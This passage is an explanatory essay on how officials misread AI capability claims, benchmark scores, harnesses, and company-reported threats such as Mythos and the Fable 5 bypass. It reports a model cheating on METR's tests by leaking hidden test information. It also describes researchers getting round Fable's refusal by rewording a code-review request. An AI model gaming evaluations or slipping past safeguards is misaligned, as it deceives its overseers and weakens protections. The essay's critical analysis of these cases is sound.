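Impressive experiences can mislead in the same way. García Martínez jokes that seeing one robot do a backflip gives people a better gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. But a backflip shows that engineers have become good at making robots balance, which has little to do with whether a language model could help someone break into a bank. The same staffer might well have gone from dismissal to hype after watching one, without learning anything relevant.

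#### The launch of GPT-5

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 came from the way OpenAI launched it. Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch. Users disliked the new model's colder manner so much that OpenAI brought back its predecessor, GPT-4o (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI also set tight limits on use, and the software that routed questions to different versions of the model was faulty.

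That weekend David Sacks of the White House wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning predictions that one company's model would start to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his reasons, which were that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also quotes him calling predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

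Sacks had a point about the scenario he described, since it would be odd for five American companies to be in close competition if one company's model had begun to pull away from the rest. But we can infer much less about other dangers from that competition. Several companies with similar scores may all be improving quickly, and if one of their models can break into a power grid, the others may soon be able to do so too. An official who remembered only that the "doomers" had been wrong would be drawing a much broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

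Sacks qualified his claims. He wrote, "None of this is to gainsay the progress," and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Fortune (2025) placed him near the middle of the argument between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei about AI's effects. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-5 changed his mind, since the reasons he gave were about competition across the industry.

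Transformer worried that GPT-5's launch would give Sacks and others a false sense of security. It predicted that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up the story of an AI slowdown, although Sacks was the only official it quoted. It argued that GPT-5 was never likely to bring a big leap because it was not much larger than OpenAI's previous models. GPT-5's benchmark scores and its result on METR's measure of task length were in line with the existing trend.

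The name caused part of the problem. OpenAI had led people to expect a much larger and more capable model with each new number, then gave the number to what Transformer called a refinement. The version number was in effect a vendor claim, and when the public tested the model, it fell short of that claim. People could fairly conclude that OpenAI had oversold this product, but the broken software and the colder manner were not evidence about how fast AI in general was improving.

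Altman told Congress in May 2023 that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer agreed that this had mostly worked. But if officials judge progress by product launches, their beliefs will depend on what a company decides to sell, when, and under what name.

#### Sacks on Mythos

Eight months later, Sacks was more impressed when he discussed the warnings over Mythos from Anthropic, a company he had often criticised. "Is this a tactic? Is this part of their Chicken Little routine?" he asked on the podcast he co-hosts, according to the Associated Press. He answered that he would give Anthropic credit in this case, and that the cyber claim was "more on the real side".

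His reason did not depend on trusting Anthropic. He argued that models were getting better at writing code, so they would also get better at finding bugs. Some bugs are security weaknesses, and a model that can find several may be able to combine them into an attack. This made the claim plausible before Anthropic said anything, so in effect he started with a belief higher than 20%.

Sacks's agreement was also better evidence than praise from one of Anthropic's admirers, who might have endorsed the claim either way. But he hadn't tested the model, and his argument could not show how large the danger was. The UK AI Security Institute did test it, and found that it was a "step up" from earlier models and "can exploit systems with weak security posture". This supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but doesn't establish the company's stronger claim that the model could surpass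 human experts, since badly defended systems are easier to break into.

The Trump administration's policy changed too. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked an order requiring companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that after Mythos, the White House cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Whether this was an overreaction depends partly on the results of the NSA's own tests, which the government has not published.

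### Whether the warnings are marketing

Others asked Sacks's question about tactics before he did, and people who disagree with him about most things ask it too. Some of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed told her that technology executives were hyping AI to attract investment. Critics of the industry make a more elaborate version of this argument.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to speculative disasters so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. They can then claim that only the people who built these dangerous systems know how to control them. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language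 models in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them then stopped developing models.

He also notes that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. By September 2023, von der Leyen was repeating an open letter on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech, she praised voluntary rules that the companies had helped design. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that companies' constant claims that AGI is just around the corner skew many debates about how AI affects society.

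García Martínez replies to sceptical lawmakers that the warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, have issued similar warnings, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their employers in public.

This reply works well against the claim that the warnings are only a sales technique. An employee who gives up a fortune to issue a warning almost certainly believes it, because pretending would be very expensive. But somebody who has spent years in a laboratory where everyone expects superintelligence may sincerely believe something false. The warnings are also not fully independent, since the scientists and employees talk to each other and read much of the same research, so ten signatures are weaker evidence than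 ten separate judgments would be.

The failed moratorium is weaker evidence of bad faith than Kayser-Bril suggests. A company that feared the technology might still refuse to stop alone, because its rivals would carry on and it would lose its influence over the outcome. A company that wanted only publicity would have behaved the same way, so the episode is weak evidence for either motive.

Executives' conduct over Mythos is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which is hard to explain if it wanted only to sell as much as possible, although scarcity can also attract buyers. Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, told a conference in April that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within months. Someone trying only to promote the model would be unlikely to say this, but the prediction also gave companies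 and governments a reason to sign up quickly.

A company's warning about its model can be both good marketing and true. The company's motive affects how likely it would be to issue the warning even if the model were safe, and so how much weight the warning deserves, but officials can't tell from the motive alone whether the model is dangerous.

Kayser-Bril's complaint about distraction would hold even if every warning were correct, so it needs a different answer. A legislator with an hour a week for AI may spend it on catastrophic risks and never get to a biased hiring system that is already rejecting her constituents. She can't decide how to divide that hour from tests of frontier models alone. She would also need to know how many people systems like the hiring one harm now, and the companies that warn about future models may not have those figures.

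## How benchmark scores are misread

When officials do see test results, they usually see a single percentage on a briefing slide. That percentage depends on the testers' choice of tasks, the software around the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the people the model is compared with. Each of these choices can change the percentage by more than the gap between two rival models. Most of these choices are reasonable, but an official who sees only the percentage can easily misread it.

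### The tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model gets a description of each problem and the unfixed code, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers removed faulty problems from an older collection, and developers soon reported scores on it for most new models. OpenAI stopped using it 18 months after releasing it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

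OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One problem concerned a tool that draws diagrams of computer code. The hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but the problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

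The 59% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models tended to fail. The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, and scores had risen by only six points in six months. Models were running out of problems they could fairly be expected to solve, but an official could have taken the small rise as a sign that AI progress was slowing.

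OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of one problem and its fix word for word when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so nobody can work out the net error from the percentage alone. OpenAI had an interest in abandoning the test, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record on it. But the problems are public, so any engineer can check OpenAI's examples.

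OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and within months withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

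The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

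FrontierMath had errors too, but correcting them raised the scores. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes this set of very hard mathematics problems and runs it with OpenAI's support. In a May 2026 notice on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch said that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board, but models ranked in much the same order, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

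Before June, an official could have used FrontierMath to see which model led, but would have underestimated how much difficult mathematics the models could do. Anyone who now compares a score on the new version with one on the old will mistake some of the increase caused by the correction for progress in the models.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day of its launch in September 2026 and published two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it has during a test, what it remembers and how many attempts it gets.

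ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups for testing the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no reasoning effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

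OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the GPT-5.6 Sol model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the rules again. With OpenAI's preferred settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but its products use the same settings, so this is a fair argument about what those products can do.

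An official who wants to compare Astra with another company's model should use 62.7%, because the conditions are the same for both. The 99.9% figure is a better guide to what a capable customer could get out of Astra on this kind of puzzle.

The choice of software used to run a model has more serious consequences in security. In September 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get in breaking into a corporate network on its own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a harness, software that connected the model to hacking tools and kept it on task. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. An official who had seen only the ranking might have restricted Mythos and ignored Sonnet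 5.

Booz Allen (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The company sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But ARC Prize, which sells no such product, also found that the harness can make an enormous difference.

### Attempts and success rates

METR runs each task six times per model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A company could truthfully report that GPT-5 can solve about two-thirds of these tasks, or that it reliably solves about one-third. The higher figure matters more for judging what an attacker could do with the model, and the lower one for judging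 a tool that has to work every time.

METR summarises such results as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

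This curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, T is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. In late 2025, on its task set at the time, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, which gives the following predictions.

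| Time a skilled human needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A slide could describe the model as good for nearly five hours of work or for less than half an hour, and both figures would come from the same curve.

Both figures are also imprecise. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% figure. One of the measure's developers, who wrote the post, says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The 80% figure can also fall when a model improves. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so solving a few more very long tasks flattens it, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does as well as before on short tasks.

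A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, based on how long they take people. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so Opus 4.5 might complete a five-hour task in an hour. It might also run all night and fail. An agency also couldn't hand over all its five-hour tasks, because the model would fail at about half of the five-hour tasks in METR's collection, and METR notes that some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating.

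The measure also mostly covers tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

### What counts as success

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. METR's report on the model (METR, 2026) gives the results under three different rules for scoring these runs.

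| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide because excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

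A company might prefer to report 270 hours when selling a model and 11.3 hours when reassuring a regulator. An official should ask how the runs in which the model cheated were counted, because the answer may be more useful than the time horizon itself. A model that passes a test by breaking the rules has shown some skill at finding loopholes, without showing that it can do the task.

Scores also depend on whether unfinished work counts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests whether models can carry out long office tasks on a computer, such as submitting an expense claim when the receipts are confusing and a new email changes the requirements halfway through. It checks an average of 27 points per task. If each point counts equally, a model that gets 26 of 27 right but does not submit the claim receives 96% of the partial credit, even though the employee is not reimbursed.

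Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a rival, Qwen-CUA-Max, completed 21.2% and earned 53.3% in its developers' own tests. Each company could therefore truthfully claim first place on one of the two measures, and the gap in completed tasks is less than one task.

Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on an older version of the benchmark, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes, compared with 1.6 hours in the newer one. An aide who saw only the older score might think that AI could take over much of her office's paperwork. She should look at how often the model fully completes tasks, since somebody has to find and finish whatever it leaves undone. Partial progress can matter more when assessing a threat, because a criminal may be able to complete the last steps himself.

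### Which humans

Companies often compare their models with people, but the people tested differ greatly from one benchmark to another. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for puzzle experience. The human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, though only with the harness that also produced the 99.9% score.

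ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games. OpenAI analysed records of the human tests and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. Both statements can be true, because a game is solvable if some people finish it, even if others give up. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% on the public games looks poor if the human figure is taken as 100%, but fairly close to human performance if it is taken as 48%. OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish the lower figure, but that figure is the better guide to how an ordinary person does.

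METR's comparison group is made up of skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. They are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. A "four-hour task" on METR's scale may therefore take an agency's own engineer much less than four hours.

### The headline

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after Astra's launch and made the new model look almost 13 times better. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

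OpenAI had announced in its launch post that Astra saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, but did not name the harness in that sentence. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the post and found that five other results had been changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. An aide who copied the figure at 5.20 that afternoon would have told her minister 2%. A competing model's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%.

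OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. An executive at Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and that companies should say what they changed. These are fair points, and not every edit favoured OpenAI. An official who quotes a score from a launch post should also record the date, the version of the test and the harness (the software used to run it), so that others can still check the score a month later.

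### From a score to a real threat

Even an accurate score measures only what a model did in a test. Frontier models have outperformed experts on questions about biology laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which can be misread as evidence that they could turn a novice into a virologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped novices with real laboratory work.

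The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 also had access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

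Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, this result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Using pooled data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

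The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends partly on watching how someone uses their hands. A written virology exam doesn't test these things, so a high score is weak evidence that a novice could complete the work.

The trial doesn't prove that AI is no help to amateurs building viruses, even for the models it used, though someone inclined to dismiss the risk might cite it that way. Those models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, though they would help less with unsteady hands or contaminated cells. People have also had more practice using AI models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so officials don't know how much the answer has changed.

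Hacking tests come closer to measuring the real threat than biology tests do, because a model can run the commands itself and doesn't need a novice to do lab work. But a practice network may still lack the defenders and odd configurations of a real one, which also limits what the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests can show.

### When an old score understates

The best result on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. An official briefed that spring could correctly have written in a note that the best models could hardly play the benchmark's games. By early September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so anybody who reused the note in an autumn speech would have been badly wrong, even though its figures were accurate when it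 was written.

Experts make this mistake too. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more moves than people even once they could solve the games, but Astra has since beaten the human baseline on nearly every level. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave an average probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three written benchmarks.

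Rapid improvement on a new benchmark is partly a result of how its designers chose the tasks. Designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, as METR says it does, so these cases don't mean that progress is always faster than expected. Still, a percentage without a date is close to useless for judging what models can do today.

### How common the faults are

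Many benchmarks get much less scrutiny than the well-known ones above. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review by 29 experts of whether 445 language model benchmarks measured what their designers said they did, such as reasoning or safety. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, a reader may not notice that a lead of 72% to 68% on a 100-question test could easily be luck.

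*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies of problems with AI benchmarks, including leaked answers, companies tuning models to do well on particular tests, and too much attention to a single score. The review can't show what share of benchmarks are sound, because the centre looked for studies that discussed shortcomings. But it appeared three months before von der Leyen's budget speech, so the Commission had staff who could have explained which conclusions test scores support.

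### One slide, read wrongly and rightly

Suppose a company shows a minister's aide a one-line slide about its new model, Halyard 3: "Solves 72% of expert-level network intrusions (human experts: 60%; Halyard 2: 24%)." The company and the test are invented.

The aide writes in her note that AI can now break into 72% of corporate networks, is better than human experts and has become three times as capable in one generation. A colleague who distrusts the company calls the figures marketing and tells her to delete the paragraph.

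Then she asks for the technical appendix. The company ran the test in March on 50 practice networks that nobody was defending. Halyard 3 had the company's best harness and five attempts at each network, and a single success counted as a pass. The human experts and Halyard 2 had one attempt each, and Halyard 2 ran without the harness. On its first attempts alone, Halyard 3 broke into 22 of the 50 networks, or 44%.

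With one attempt each, the experts did better than Halyard 3, by 60% to 44%, though with only 50 networks that gap could be due to chance. The aide can't tell how much of the improvement over Halyard 2 came from the model, because the harness and the number of attempts changed as well. Her colleague was wrong too, since a criminal can also buy a good harness and try five times. She rewrites the paragraph:

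"In March, Halyard 3 broke into 36 of 50 undefended practice networks when it had five tries at each, and into 22 on the first try. Human experts broke into 30 with one try at each. We don't know how Halyard 3 would do against a network that somebody is watching, and a newer model would probably do better."

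## Threat assessments that rest on company reports

When officials judge who is using AI to cause harm, and how serious the harm is, they often depend on a company's account of events that only the company recorded. Nobody can rerun an attack to check that account, whereas an official who doubts a benchmark score can ask another laboratory to repeat the test.

### What only the company can see

Suppose a hacker uses Claude to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital's logs may show when the intrusion happened and which addresses it came from, but they can't show whether a person or a model wrote the commands. Anthropic has the hacker's instructions, Claude's answers and the account details. An intelligence agency would see both sets of records only if the hospital and Anthropic shared them, or if it was already watching the hacker.

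Companies also see attacks on themselves, such as attempts to copy a model by asking it millions of questions, and they test new models before anyone else can. Their logs can be excellent evidence, because computers record events automatically as they happen. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and its own analysts interpret the logs.

### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. In this case government agencies had tested the model, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about what it could do.

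Warner was speaking at an open hearing. The witnesses listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. None represented the agencies that had tested Mythos, so none was likely to correct the claim.

Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker version, which NDTV carried. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports another account, from Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist. A US official had told Joshi that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

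After finding a flaw, an attacker often still has to write code that exploits it, get past other defences and reach something worth stealing. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the public internet, so an outsider would first need a way in, which a red team may already have. Even if Warner's version is accurate, the test would not show that a foreign hacker with Mythos could do the same.

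The public can't tell which version is right, because the NSA declined to comment and Rudd's words to Warner are not public. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so the stronger version helped his case. Eight days earlier, according to FedScoop, he had told the Treasury secretary that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. The official who corrected him may also have had a motive, since governments don't want their secret networks to look easy to enter.

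The quotation changed as it spread. The Economist printed it on 14 June, and about a week later it went viral as a claim that Mythos had "hacked the NSA", according to Tom's Hardware. Joshi then wrote that it would be a mistake to read Warner literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* attributed the statement to the NSA chief, which hid that it was second-hand.

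Even the corrected reports could mislead. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* described Mythos as finding vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems. This combined two conflicting accounts, taking "found vulnerabilities" from the unnamed official, who had not said how many systems were affected, and "nearly all" from Warner.

Anthropic was still right that Mythos can find software flaws. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), and TechRadar reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those who confirmed its ability to find bugs. Outsiders could check this ability because they had the software and could inspect each flaw, but they can't do the same for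 the classified test.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The day after Warner spoke, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Only vetted organisations had access to Mythos 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June, was the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse.

The claim that prompted the directive came from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) adds that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

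Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, so its warning is hard to explain as an attempt to damage a competitor, although nobody has established whether Jassy expected such a drastic response. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). No published account shows whether they had found anything themselves or were passing on Amazon's finding. If they were passing it on, their calls gave officials no additional evidence.

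#### From a bypass to a national security threat

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the government. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her published assessment. Fable had refused to review some flawed code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers described the job differently. The researchers then worked by hand to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could also learn from the answers. Moussouris argued that defenders need this help and that removing it would make the model worse for them.

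The researchers had observed Fable finding flaws in code they supplied. Officials seem to have combined this with Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous and inferred that the public could now access Mythos's abilities through Fable. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. But the officials' inference holds only if the bypass unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked.

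Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described the findings as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

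According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had in one case also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, a fact this statement had left out. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. This was the right comparison because it measured what the bypass added to tools anyone could already use. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, since its two newest models were at stake, and its account doesn't give the number of attempts each model had.

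Alex Stamos, formerly the security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many wanted to keep the best AI tools for their own work, but that work also gave them direct experience of the competing models, which few officials had.

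Their letter was awkward for Anthropic, which says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The company argued against the directive by saying that Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, while the signatories doubted that the abilities were so exceptional. An official could accept either argument without accepting the other.

#### Whether officials acted reasonably

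The best argument for the directive is that Amazon got around the safeguards within days of launch, by simple means, and that officials couldn't know what a more determined attacker would find. Officials also say they first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks wrote that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if they describe different conversations on the same day.

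Amazon's report may also have given officials an opportunity to do what they already wanted to do. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2026) that even if Amazon's claim was sound, the order smacked "of an ongoing vendetta". Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

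The order affected many more people than its wording suggests. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The people who lost access to Mythos 5 included some of those best able to tell the government whether the threat was real, among them the UK AI Security Institute and, according to Defense One, some NSA analysts.

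The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

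The reversal fits Anthropic's view that the threat was small but doesn't prove that view, because the company had changed the safeguards and made promises in the meantime. A more lasting result may be the method that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting to rate such bypasses. It has four criteria: how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could discover it. The first is what officials most needed to know on 12 June.

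### An espionage campaign run by AI

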